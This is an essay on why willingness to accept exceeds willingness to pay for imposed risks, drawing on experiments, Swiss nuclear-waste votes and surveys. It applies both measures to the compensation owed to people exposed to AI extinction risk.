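In the loss-aversion account, a new hazard is only a loss of safety. But a villager who learns that a chemical plant will add 1 in 10,000 to her annual risk of death may also think that its owners are wronging her. She would have no such complaint about a landslide that carried the same risk. If she asks for more money because she feels wronged, part of the gap between WTA and WTP comes from her objection rather than from loss aversion.

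### Telling an objection from loss aversion

Suppose she weighs losses and gains equally and would pay v to remove the risk. To accept it from the works, she wants v plus a further sum, m, for the wrong. Her ratio is:

WTA/WTP = (v + m)/v = 1 + m/v

Loss aversion multiplies her price, while an objection adds an amount, m, to it. If the wrong is endangering her at all, m may be about the same for large and small dangers. The table compares an objection worth $3,000 with a loss-aversion coefficient, λ, of 2, for someone who sees payments as losses.

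| Annual risk of death | v | Ratio from the objection | Ratio from loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | 31 | 4 |

The two explanations imply the same answer at 1 in 10,000, so a survey that asks about only one size of increase, as the New Zealand and Greensboro surveys did, can't tell them apart. Even if the ratio rose as the risk shrank, that would not be conclusive, since any burden that doesn't depend on the size of the risk, such as the bother of dealing with the company, would have the same effect.

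Other tests can separate moral objection from loss aversion. If people demand more because they object to a wrong, they should ask for more when a person causes the harm than when nature does, and more when taking the money would make them partly responsible for it. Some should refuse any sum, and some might accept the risk for nothing but reject it once somebody offers to pay. Loss aversion can't produce that last pattern, because a person who would take a risk for nothing should also take it for $1,000, however loss-averse she is.

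It is hard to attribute a high WTA to missing consent, because a WTA question is a request for consent. If the villager takes the money, she has agreed to the risk. She may still demand a lot because her agreement would expose her neighbours, because she dislikes selling her safety, or because she doubts that the works would respect a refusal, but these objections are different from an objection to not being asked.

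The sum that would compensate her if the works opened without asking is C in this equation:

W(y + C, r + Δ, not asked) = W(y, r)

If being put at risk without being asked is in itself bad for her, C is larger than the sum she would accept in a trade she was free to decline. An ordinary survey would then understate the harm of imposing the risk on her.

### Responsibility for killing a tree

*Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept* (Hoffman and Spitzer, 1993) describes a 1992 experiment in which Rebecca Boyce and colleagues tested the effect of responsibility using Norfolk Island pines, houseplants that look like small pine trees. Buyers started with $40, and sellers with $30 and a tree. Everyone went through ten practice auctions before a real one. The experimenters told half the groups nothing about what would happen to leftover trees. They told the other groups that they would kill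 every tree nobody bought or kept, and one randomly chosen participant watched them do it and reported back.

| What participants knew | Mean WTA | Mean WTP | WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the leftover trees | $8.00 | $4.81 | 1.7 |
| The experimenters would kill them | $18.43 | $7.81 | 2.4 |

The threat raised both prices, which makes sense if people cared about the tree's survival, but it raised the sellers' price far more. If it had only made a tree more valuable to everybody, the ratio of WTA to WTP would have stayed at about 1.7, and WTA would have been about $13. Sellers wanted over $5 more than that, roughly half of the gap between WTA ($18.43) and WTP ($7.81).

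Responsibility is a natural explanation for the extra $5. Many people think a seller who sells a tree to people who will kill it behaves worse than a buyer who doesn't pay to save a tree that was going to die anyway, although the tree dies in both cases.

The pricing procedure adds some doubt. Hoffman and Spitzer say that successful buyers paid their own bid and successful sellers received their own asking price, which would have rewarded bluffing. They also call the procedure incentive-compatible, so they may have misdescribed the payment rule. But both halves of the experiment used the same rule, so bluffing is unlikely to explain why the ratio rose when the trees were going to die.

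In an earlier experiment with little moral content, Don Coursey, John Hovis and William Schulze asked people to hold a safe but very bitter liquid in their mouths for twenty seconds. In surveys, people wanted $7 to $15 to do it and would pay $3 to $4.50 to avoid it. Over ten rounds of auctions, the average WTA fell to about $4, close to WTP. Hoffman and Spitzer, however, cite a re-analysis by Robin Gregory and Lita Furby that still found a gap of about $1. For the doomed trees, the gap was more than $10 after the same number of practice rounds. The comparison is loose because the goods and the auctions differed, but it suggests that practice removes confusion more easily than it removes a sense of responsibility.

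Later experiments found the same kind of difference with other goods. In one, people showed almost no gap for conventional eggs, but their average WTA for ecologically produced eggs was more than 1.5 times their average WTP. *The Willingness to Pay-Willingness to Accept Gap Revisited* reports an experiment with real money and contributions to a good cause. Its results fit the hypothesis that the gap persists for goods with a moral character, and that differences in emotions and moral perceptions largely explain it. The researchers measured those feelings, but people who feel strongly about a cause may also differ in other ways that affect their prices.

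In all of these experiments, the harm falls on something other than the participant. The seller of the tree shares responsibility for harm to it but is not at risk herself. A villager who votes to admit the chemical works may be both responsible and at risk, since she would expose her neighbours and children as well as herself. Responsibility could therefore explain part of her high price, and it could help to explain the New Zealand survey, where respondents chose for their whole household. It explains little about the price she would ask for a risk that fell on her alone.

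### Harm from people and harm from nature

*Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reviews research in which people's stated values for a good depended on whether human action or nature had reduced it. Baron counts this as a bias because he considers the cause irrelevant to how much the good is worth. He also notes that some judgements of value reflect moral opinions about actions. A respondent who is angry at a polluter may express that anger through the dollar amount she states, because the survey gives her no other way to do so.

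A human cause can raise or lower WTP, so it does not necessarily widen the gap. *Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support for Wildlife Conservation*, published in 2020, describes both effects. Outrage makes people willing to pay more to deal with a problem that humans caused, but people who don't feel responsible for the problem are willing to pay less, particularly when they blame a negligent or polluting firm. For the second effect, the paper cites work by Walker and colleagues, who compared human and natural causes in 1999.

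Suppose someone would pay $1,000 to remove a natural risk and would want $4,000 to take it on, a WTA/WTP ratio of 4. If the same risk came from a factory, she might want $6,000. If outrage also raised her WTP to $1,500, the ratio would still be 4, and an analyst who looked only at ratios would miss her anger. If she instead thought the factory ought to pay and offered only $500, the ratio would be 12, even though she valued her safety as much as before. Her WTP would have fallen by half because of her view about who should pay.

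A study of human-caused risks therefore needs to report WTA and WTP separately. The moral objection hypothesis predicts a higher WTA for the factory. A lower WTP may instead be a protest against being asked to pay, which raises the ratio of WTA to WTP without raising the compensation anyone demands.

### When money reduces support

Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying people to agree to something could weaken their other reasons for agreeing, and used blood donation as his example. Economists had traditionally expected payment to add to those reasons. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, tested Titmuss's argument on a plan to store nuclear waste in Switzerland.

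The proposed site was at Wellenberg, in the commune of Wolfenschiessen. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that 50.8% of 305 residents were willing to accept the site when the survey didn't mention money, and 24.6% once it offered compensation. In another survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the offer, which went up to $8,700 per person, made no difference.

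In the first survey, then, at least 26 of every 100 residents would have hosted the waste without payment but not for several thousand dollars, so they have no WTA in the ordinary sense. This is inconsistent with both standard theory and simple loss aversion.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that an offer of money weakened people's sense of civic duty, an effect called crowding-out. Someone may accept a nuclear waste site because the country has to put it somewhere. Once she is offered money, she may feel that she is taking a bribe, or she may start weighing the payment against the risk and decide that the payment is too low.

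The offer may also have changed what people believed about the danger. Bolle contrasts crowding-out with a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which people take a higher price as a sign that the thing on offer is worse. A resident who had assumed the site was safe might wonder why anybody would pay her thousands of dollars to live near it. On this reading, she has raised her estimate of the risk and has no moral objection to the money. The flat response to larger offers also fits this reading if the extra money and the extra alarm roughly cancel out.

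The Swiss surveys are weak evidence of objection to imposed risk. Half of the residents in Wolfenschiessen accepted the site without asking for anything, which means that many objected to the payment rather than the danger.

### The same village, with a different payment

Payment did not always deter the villagers. Année Politique Suisse describes an agreement under which the commune was to receive 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for forty years, and the canton's electricity company would get free power worth about the same. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63% of Wolfenschiessen's voters approved hosting the company that would build and run the repository in a 1994 vote.

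Paying just the 305 people surveyed $8,700 a year would have cost roughly as much as the whole village was going to get, so the villagers were not being offered a larger sum. But the money would go to the commune rather than to individuals, which meant nobody had to put a price on her own safety or personally accept money for it. The villagers were also making a real decision about a definite agreement, which they could refuse.

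It is unclear how much the money helped, because Wolfenschiessen never voted on the same plan without it, and voters may differ from survey respondents. But the result shows that an offer of money does not always destroy support for a hazardous site, even in the place best known for that effect.

The village's approval was not enough, because the canton of Nidwalden also had to grant a concession, and 52.5% of its voters rejected it in June 1995. In 2002, 57.5% of the canton's voters opposed a more limited test gallery. Nuclear Engineering International reports that voters in the host community, which would have gained financially, were again in favour. That pattern looks more like ordinary self-interest than an aversion to being paid.

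In a third vote in 2011, after a change in Swiss law had removed the canton's power to veto the site, nearly 80% voted against it, according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*. This is the closest the Swiss evidence comes to a change in consent, but the jump in opposition is weak evidence that consent matters. Some voters may have resented losing their veto, but others may have found it easier to vote no when the vote could not settle the matter, and sixteen years had passed since the first vote.

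The Swiss nuclear industry now avoids describing such payments as a price for danger. swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation* says that operators make them voluntarily to recognise a region's contribution to a task for all of society, and that the parties will negotiate the amount. Given the earlier surveys, this wording is probably wise, but the industry's use of it does not show that it changes anyone's mind.

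### Refusals on principle

Some people refuse any sum because they think the trade itself is wrong. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Mark Spranca call the values behind such refusals protected values, and define them as absolute values that people resist trading off against others, especially economic ones. They propose that these values express rules about actions, such as "do not destroy species", rather than judgements about consequences.

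The theory predicts that people with a protected value will care little about quantity, so that destroying one species seems about as wrong to them as destroying ten. It also predicts that they will care about their own part in the act as well as the result, which would explain the high price for the doomed trees, and that they will regard the rule as a moral obligation rather than a matter of taste. The insensitivity to quantity matters most for compensation. A villager whose rule is "nobody may endanger me for profit" may object as much to a risk of 1 in a million as to a risk of 1 in 1,000. In that case, making the works safer would not bring her price down to anything the owners could pay.

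Her refusal doesn't mean that she places an infinite value on her safety. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues point out that people with protected values seem to act as if the value had infinite utility, and doubt that the idea is coherent. Someone who valued her safety infinitely would spend everything she had on the smallest reduction in risk, and would never cross a road. A rule against letting companies endanger people for money doesn't require either, so she can follow it and still drive to work.

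Philip Tetlock and his colleagues study a similar reaction to what they call taboo trade-offs. As *What's bad is easy* describes their work, people are likely to treat a trade as taboo when asked to express something like freedom in an unfamiliar unit like dollars. In an experiment the group published in 2000, people judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick child and saving the hospital's money. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose the child. Respondents to a compensation survey face a similar trade-off between safety and money, so some may refuse to make it in order to show that they are not the sort of person who would consider it.

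Many of these refusals are less firm than they sound. In 2000, Baron and Leshner found that asking people with protected values to think of counterexamples made some of them more willing to accept trade-offs. A villager who says that no benefit could justify exposing people to a chemical hazard might hesitate if the chemical works made the only treatment for a common cancer.

That finding has limits, because someone who moves from "never" to "only for a very good reason" has not named a price, and her reason may be saving other people's lives rather than gaining money herself. Probing questions can also pressure respondents to seem reasonable. Baron and Leshner don't treat refusals as mere posturing, and they argue that people who break their own rules in practice may still want public decisions to respect those rules.

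Of the roughly 18% of New Zealanders who refused any sum, some would probably accept money after discussion and some would not. An analyst therefore can't assume that all of them have an infinite WTA or that all of them misunderstood the survey.

### Starr on voluntary risks

The idea that people object to imposed risks is much older than these experiments. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr claimed in *Science* that the public accepts voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. He compared death rates from voluntary activities, such as skiing and smoking, with those from involuntary risks, such as electric power, and compared the risks with estimates of their benefits. He assumed that society had adjusted both kinds of risk to levels it found acceptable.

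Critics objected that accident statistics can't show whether people approve of a risk, since people may put up with a danger because they don't know about it or can't do anything about it. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and others asked people directly which risks they found acceptable. People did hold involuntary risks to stricter standards, but they did the same for risks that were unfamiliar, uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic. Since nuclear power is all of these and skiing is none of them, comparing the two can't show how much of the difference is due to voluntariness.

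The thousandfold figure should therefore not be used to calculate compensation. Even if it were right, it would compare how much risk people tolerate, not how much money they would want for the same risk.

### The share of the gap

Boyce's experiment comes closest to measuring moral objection, which could account for about half of the gap it found. But that gap was small and concerned a houseplant, and the objection reflects responsibility for harm to something other than oneself. Applying the same share to a risk of death would be a guess.

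The New Zealand survey suggests that objection to a wrongdoer is not the main cause of the gap for safety, since its median ratio was about 8 even though there was no firm or agency to blame. Money lotteries also support this conclusion, because people show a ratio of about 2 for tickets that raise no obvious moral question. Other moral concerns, such as a parent's duty to protect her children, may have contributed to the New Zealand ratio, but they would also apply to risks that people choose.

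Objection to imposed risk probably adds to a gap that would be large anyway. It probably explains more of the refusals to accept any sum than of the finite prices, because people who think a trade is wrong have little reason to negotiate a price. No one knows how much it adds for a new and serious hazard, so there is no basis for giving a percentage.

The main reason is that none of these studies varied consent by itself. Boyce varied the fate of a tree, the Swiss surveys varied the payment, and research on human causes varies who is to blame. In a direct test, researchers would describe the same 1 in 10,000 risk from the same chemical works to everyone. They would tell one group that the works will open only if they agree, and the other that it has already opened without asking them. They would then ask the first group for the smallest payment they would take to agree, and the second for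 the payment that would leave them no worse off than before. If the second group named higher sums, the difference would be the extra compensation people want for not being asked.

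## How much would each measure require for AI risk?

Estimating willingness to pay (WTP) to avoid AI risk requires a probability of death and a value of a statistical life (VSL). Estimating willingness to accept (WTA) also requires a ratio of WTA to WTP. The ratio is the least reliable of the three inputs, because the studies that measured it dealt with things like mugs, road accidents and household chemicals, which are a poor guide to a danger that could kill everyone at once.

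### What people would pay to remove a 1% risk

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a statistical life. He takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next two decades. Removing that risk is then worth:

$10,000,000 × 1% = $100,000 per person

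This $100,000 is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000, but it protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Jones suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be justified if the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years.

The $100,000 is a WTP figure. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones asks how much society would "pay to avoid" a 1% chance of a death. In his paper, he assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. People in his calculation have no right to a world without the risk, so they have to pay to avoid it.

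Jones isn't asking what anyone should pay the people exposed, and the two sums can be very different. He gives a simple rule for safety spending:

share of GDP spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. He puts the value of a life at 180 times a year's consumption. With a 1% risk, the product of the three is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of GDP. His full model gives 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, if spending can remove at most half of the risk and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

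Less effective safety research leaves more risk to compensate. If its effectiveness were zero, the rule would recommend spending nothing, but people would still bear the whole 1% risk, so compensation would still start from $100,000 each.

### Giving up most of consumption

Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a larger risk in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses a slang term for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity in a world where AI makes consumption grow by up to 40% a year. The planner can remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction by giving up a fixed share of consumption every year, forever. Across the growth and discount rates they try, the planner would give up about 70% or more. In their central case, with 30% growth, the share is 87.5%.

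These results assume logarithmic utility, which means that each 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Their equations then reduce to:

share given up = 1 − e^(−p × (ln c + g/ρ))

Here p is the risk, g is the growth rate, ρ is the discount rate (how much less the planner cares about later years), and c is today's consumption divided by the minimum needed for survival. The published results imply that c is about 47,000, which has a natural logarithm of 10.8. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the exponent is −0.1 × (10.8 + 10), or −2.08, which leaves the planner with 12.5% of consumption.

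Nearly half of that exponent comes from the growth the planner expects. If consumption were cut to an eighth of today's level and then grew 30% a year, it would recover in about seven years, and everyone would be richer than now after that. Most households don't expect such growth, so the result isn't evidence that they would give up seven-eighths of their present income. Like Jones's $100,000, it is a WTP figure for a world in which nobody can stop AI development.

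### From WTP to WTA

The table multiplies Jones's $100,000 by three ratios of WTA to WTP. The last column divides the total for 340 million Americans by a GDP of about $29 trillion.

| Ratio | Where the ratio comes from | Per person | All Americans | Years of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WTP itself | $100,000 | $34 trillion | 1.2 |
| 1.1 | Standard theory, for a 1% risk of death | $110,000 | $37 trillion | 1.3 |
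| 3.3 | Tunçel and Hammitt's average for all goods | $330,000 | $112 trillion | 3.9 |
| 7.2 | Horowitz and McConnell's average for all goods | $720,000 | $245 trillion | 8.4 |
| Any, with refusals | Surveys in which some people refuse any sum | No finite sum for those who refuse | No finite total | None |

These sums show how much the answer depends on the ratio, but they are not estimates of what Americans would accept. The ratios of 3.3 and 7.2 come mostly from experiments on other goods, and the safety studies among them generally involved much smaller changes in risk. The range of 4 to 8 from careful safety surveys would give $400,000 to $800,000, but those surveys were also about everyday dangers. Multiplying by the ratio may also count part of the gap twice, because the $10 million VSL is based partly on the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs.

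An official who pays $330,000 instead of $100,000 has also decided to honour the whole gap, whatever caused it.

If Americans refused as often as the New Zealanders in the road survey, about 61 million people would turn down every offer. Any total would then depend mainly on the amount an analyst assigned to those people.

The probability matters as much as the ratio. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 10%, his multiplication gives $1 million per person, but the method is inaccurate for a risk that large. The first woman in the earlier example would pay $666,667 to remove a 10% risk but want $2.5 million to take it on. She would refuse any sum for a risk of one in six.

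### What a $50 billion fund would cover

A government might instead decide how much money to raise and then ask how much risk it would pay for. Suppose it collected $50 billion from AI developers and shared it equally among 340 million Americans. Each would get about $147. The risk this covers is:

$147 ÷ ($10,000,000 × ratio)

The payment covers a risk of about 1.5 in 100,000 at the WTP rate, 0.45 in 100,000 if WTA is 3.3 times WTP, and 0.2 in 100,000 if WTA is 7.2 times WTP. A 1% risk is about 680 times the largest of these.

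A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would need a full year's revenue to create this fund. To pay the $34 trillion that a 1% risk requires at the WTP rate, it would need 680 years' revenue. Cash compensation is therefore feasible only if the risk is very small. For a risk of 1 in a million, each American would need $10 at the WTP rate or $72 at a WTA/WTP ratio of 7.2, so the fund's $147 per person would be more than enough.

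The fund would cover a much smaller risk per person if it also compensated people outside the United States, who would be exposed to the same catastrophe. Split among 8 billion people, $50 billion is $6.25 each, which covers a risk of 0.6 in a million at the US VSL. People with less money generally can't pay as much for safety, so using a lower VSL for poorer countries would let the fund cover a larger risk.

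### What people might accept in return for the benefits

The sums so far are based only on AI's dangers. If AI also cured diseases and raised incomes, some people would want less money to accept the risk, and some would want none.

Suppose AI gave a woman a 1% chance of dying but lowered her chance of dying from disease by 0.4 percentage points over the same period. Her overall risk would rise by 0.6 points, or $60,000 at the WTP rate. At a WTA/WTP ratio of 3.3, she would want $198,000 if she considered only the net rise, but $290,000 if she saw a loss of safety worth $330,000 and a separate gain worth $40,000. People who don't expect to benefit from AI's cures would want the full $330,000.

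Jones asked in earlier work how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He reports that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Longer life matters so much because an extra year, unlike an extra dollar, keeps its value when people are rich.

Growiec and Prettner similarly ask how much risk of immediate extinction a planner would accept to raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept up to 45%. They prefer a version in which the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption rises, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 1.5 instead of 1, and the limit is then only 0.28%. Utility has a ceiling in this version, and the planner is already so close to it that even enormous growth adds little.

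The 0.28% limit depends on a very high value of life. In the preferred version, with c at 47,000, a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Jones's figure for a 40-year-old with 40 years to live is 180 years' consumption, or 4.5 for each year of life, about a hundredth as much. If c is chosen to match Jones's value, the same equations give a limit of about 20%. In the logarithmic version, a year of life is worth 10.8 times a year's consumption, which is much closer to Jones's figure. The 0.28% limit is therefore weak evidence that a sensible planner would turn down nearly any AI risk, but the 45% limit doesn't establish that a risk that large is safe to impose. Both limits assume that everyone shares in the growth.

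### Aaronson's 2% limit

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses Scott Aaronson's 2023 proposal that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson, a computer scientist, put his own at 2% because he thinks the hope that AI will save us from the many other threats to humanity is worth that much risk.

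This is a WTA answer, but the compensation Aaronson wants is protection from other dangers, not money. At $10 million per life, he would accept a risk valued at $200,000 without asking for payment. His answer doesn't cover what people who expect less from AI would demand, and he treats the limit as a matter of individual judgement.

Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 2% were acceptable for one release, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and for the releases of every competitor. If each release carried its own independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction after n releases would be:

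1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the total risk would reach 18% after 10 releases and pass 50% at the 35th. To keep the total over 35 equally risky releases to 2%, developers would have to keep the risk of each below about 0.06%. The risks may not be independent, since many models could share the same flaw, but the objection still holds. Aaronson's limit, as Häggström describes it, covers continued AI development as a whole, so the objection applies only to using it as a limit for each release.

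The same problem applies to compensation, because a government that paid people for only one release would leave the risks of later releases uncompensated. At the WTP rate, each of the 35 releases with a 0.06% risk would require roughly another $6,000 per person.

Häggström declines to name his own limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He points out that even a 1 in a million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He hesitates to base a prohibition on that calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses leads to disputed conclusions.

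### What the public says

A recent Australian survey comes close to asking the public how much risk it would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half of the 933 Australians surveyed would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. This is a WTA question in which the compensation is generous but not monetary. If a catastrophe meant immediate death, someone with 40 years left to live could expect 59.4 years by accepting (99% of 60) and only 40 by refusing.

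A person who cared only about living longer would take that trade. The half who refused may have cared about everyone else who would die, doubted that AI could deliver the benefits, or objected to anybody taking such a gamble. They may also have found 1% hard to think about. Noetel's article, which argues for stronger regulation, doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

In the same survey, about 80% of respondents said they would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. These answers resemble WTP, except that respondents would give up time instead of money for more safety. Converting the answers to dollars would require knowing what respondents thought they would lose by waiting, because someone who expects little from AI gives up almost nothing by supporting a delay.

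Other surveys ask about AI risk more loosely:

- In a US survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, a majority said that developers should never build expert-level AI, or should build it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable. This sets a condition but no numerical limit.
- The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. These people at least don't rule out AI on principle.
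- Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) asked 1,000 people whether they agreed that "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks." About 35% agreed, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither.
- In a 2026 poll by the Lowy Institute, 64% of Australians said that the risks outweigh the benefits, up 12 points from 2024.

People who think the benefits outweigh the risks might accept AI without payment, but the last two surveys don't show how many would. Neither question gives a probability of death, and respondents may have been thinking of job losses or deepfakes.

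None of these surveys asks how much money people would want to bear AI risk, or how much they would pay to reduce it, so the ratio of WTA to WTP is unknown. The Australian answers suggest that refusals could matter more than the ratio. If half of Americans also refused a 1% risk for any amount of money, there would be no WTA figure for 170 million people.

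## Which measure should govern compensation to people who never agreed to the risk?

A government would have to choose a measure before it could set compensation for AI risk, and that choice depends on what people have a right to.

### The argument from entitlement

The main argument for WTA has three premises:

1. People have a right not to face a serious risk of death from somebody else's activities unless they agree to it.
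2. Anyone who puts them at risk without their agreement owes them enough to leave them, by their own judgement, no worse off than if he had respected that right.
3. Of the two measures, only WTA does this.

Compensation should therefore equal WTA.

Suppose a villager would pay at most $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, but would want at least $3,000 to take it on. If a chemical works opens nearby, exposes her to that risk without asking and pays her $1,000, she gets $2,000 less than the minimum she would have agreed to. Her willingness to pay would be the right measure only if the works were entitled to endanger her unless she paid it not to. On the view that it has no such right, she should be paid the $3,000.

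The right can't cover every risk, because ordinary life would then be impossible. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and he would not object to an AI model whose risk was as small as 10⁻³⁰. The right probably needs an exception for shared risks too. Drivers endanger one another, but each of them also gets to drive, while the villager imposes no risk on the owners of the works in return. AI development mostly resembles the works, because a few companies create the danger and everyone bears it, but it also resembles driving a little, because many of the people at risk use the products.

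Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump the gap in an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, while AI companies have asked almost nobody. Häggström accepts that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks the number of lives at stake and the lack of reliable probabilities give the developer an even greater duty to hold back.

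A court can't use cost-benefit analysis to decide who should hold the right, because the benefit depends on who already holds it. Hoffman and Spitzer show this with a smelter that pollutes a homeowner's air. The homeowner would pay $100 for cleaner air but wants $1,000 to put up with the smoke, and equipment to remove it costs $500. The benefit of the equipment is $1,000 if the homeowner has the right to clean air, which justifies the cost, but only $100 if the smelter has the right to pollute.

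The choice between WTA and WTP can also decide whether someone was negligent. Hoffman and Spitzer take the English case of Bessie Stone, who was hit by a ball from a cricket ground, and suppose that a higher fence would have cost $100. If she would have paid $50 to be free of the danger but wanted $150 to accept it, the club was negligent by her WTA but not by her WTP. Hammitt raised the choice of measure as a question for cost-benefit analysis, where it can decide whether a project passes. The choice depends on whether people have a right to be free of the risk, which law or ethics has to settle.

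Another objection to requiring that people be no worse off "by their own judgement" is that a nervous villager would get more than her calm neighbour for the same danger, whereas courts often ask what a reasonable person would have lost. But if the nervous villager could have turned down $2,999, the works shouldn't be able to pay her less by imposing the risk without asking. Her judgement deserves less respect if she has mistaken a 1 in 10,000 risk for 1 in 100, so the requirement is more defensible if it refers to what she would judge if she understood the risk.

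A willingness-to-accept (WTA) survey measures the price at which people would agree to a risk, which may not be the sum that compensates someone who was never asked. The claim that only WTA meets the standard for compensation may therefore be wrong, although it looks true by definition.

### The price of agreeing to an injury

*Framing the Jury* (1995), by Edward McCaffery, Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Spitzer, distinguishes two perspectives that jurors can take when they set damages. Jurors who take the "making whole" perspective ask how much money the victim needs now that the injury has happened, while those who take the "selling price" perspective ask how much the victim would have wanted beforehand to let it happen.

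Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018), in *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, report that mock jurors awarded much more when they thought about a selling price, which measures willingness to accept, than when they thought about a sum that would make the victim whole. The make-whole sum isn't willingness to pay, because the victim pays nothing. But like willingness to pay to remove a risk, it treats the damage as already part of her situation.

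The selling price seems fairer to someone who had the right to refuse, because it values the injury from the position she was in before anyone took that right away. However, it may also compensate her for regret over a choice she never made. Guria and colleagues suggest that when people consider taking money for a risk, they imagine having an accident and having only themselves to blame, which would raise their price.

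She may instead resent not being asked, which an ordinary WTA survey doesn't measure. So her WTA could be higher or lower than the sum that would compensate her. The mock-juror study can't show which, because it didn't separate regret from resentment. The study is good evidence that the wording of an official's question affects what victims receive, but not that the larger award is correct.

The choice between the two measures is very old. Legal Planet's *The Talmud and the Endowment Effect* (2013) describes a rule in the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, that values pain by what a person would ask to be paid to suffer it. In the Jerusalem Talmud, Rabbi Ze'ira instead asks what the victim would pay to avoid the pain, and Mar Uqba objects that this is not the Mishnah's question. The author reads this as a dispute about willingness to accept and willingness to pay, though he isn't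 sure of his translation.

### A world without advanced AI or the world people expect

To say that someone is worse off, an official has to compare her situation with a baseline. For AI risk, the baseline could be a world in which nobody builds advanced AI, or the world people now expect, in which companies build it whatever the public thinks. The danger is a loss compared with the first baseline, but the second already includes it, so any reduction is a gain for which people might pay.

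Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a survey of Toronto residents by the economist Jack Knetsch that shows how much the starting point can matter. Most residents would not let their annual accident risk rise from 0.5% to 1% in return for $700 more income. Most would also not give up $700 to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.5%. In each case, the majority preferred the combination of income and risk they were told they had started with.

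The law can also create a starting point. In the late 1980s, New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between cheaper car insurance with a limited right to sue and more expensive insurance with a full right. In New Jersey the limited right was the default, and about 20% of drivers chose the full one. In Pennsylvania the full right was the default, and about 75% kept it. If legislators treat AI risk as normal, people may come to value their lost safety less, and a later survey would then seem to support the legislators' decision.

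Knetsch argues that analysts should use WTA for things people currently enjoy, such as clean air, even if they have no legal right to them. He would reduce the value when people's hold on those things is insecure. Hoffman and Spitzer work out what this could mean if the insecurity is legal. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a court would uphold the villager's right to her present safety:

0.4 × $3,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $1,800

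This doesn't help the court, which would have to predict its own ruling to make it. Hoffman and Spitzer see other difficulties if people's expectations matter instead of their legal rights. People may misreport what they expect when money depends on the answer, and their honest expectations may conflict, in which case someone has to explain why one set of beliefs deserves more respect than another.

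Expectations are an especially poor baseline for AI because developers help to create them. A company would owe people WTA if its plans surprised them, but only WTP if it had first persuaded them that the plans were unstoppable. The Americans in the tap-water survey were told that their water would get riskier unless they paid, and they offered no more to prevent this than others offered for an improvement. An official who relied on such answers would let a company reduce the compensation it owed by announcing the danger early.

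People can also build their lives around the expected benefits of AI. A patient may be counting on a treatment that AI helps to develop, and she would experience a halt in AI development as a loss. But courts have usually protected what people already have more strongly than what they hope to get. Rachlinski and Wistrich quote the legal historian Patrick Atiyah, who thought that depriving someone of something he merely expects to receive was a less serious wrong than taking something he already has. People already have their present safety, while most of the benefits of advanced AI are still hopes.

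Rachlinski and Wistrich tested this intuition on 199 judges. In one version of their case, an infection caused by a hospital's negligence blinded a man who could see. In the other, a similar infection ruined an operation that would have restored a blind man's sight. The median award was $2.5 million for losing sight and $1.5 million for not regaining it, although both men ended up permanently blind. The mean awards were closer, at about $5 million and $4.2 million, and the statistical evidence for a difference was only moderate. Someone who thinks equal blindness calls for equal damages could see this as a bias, so the awards don't prove that the judges' baseline is right.

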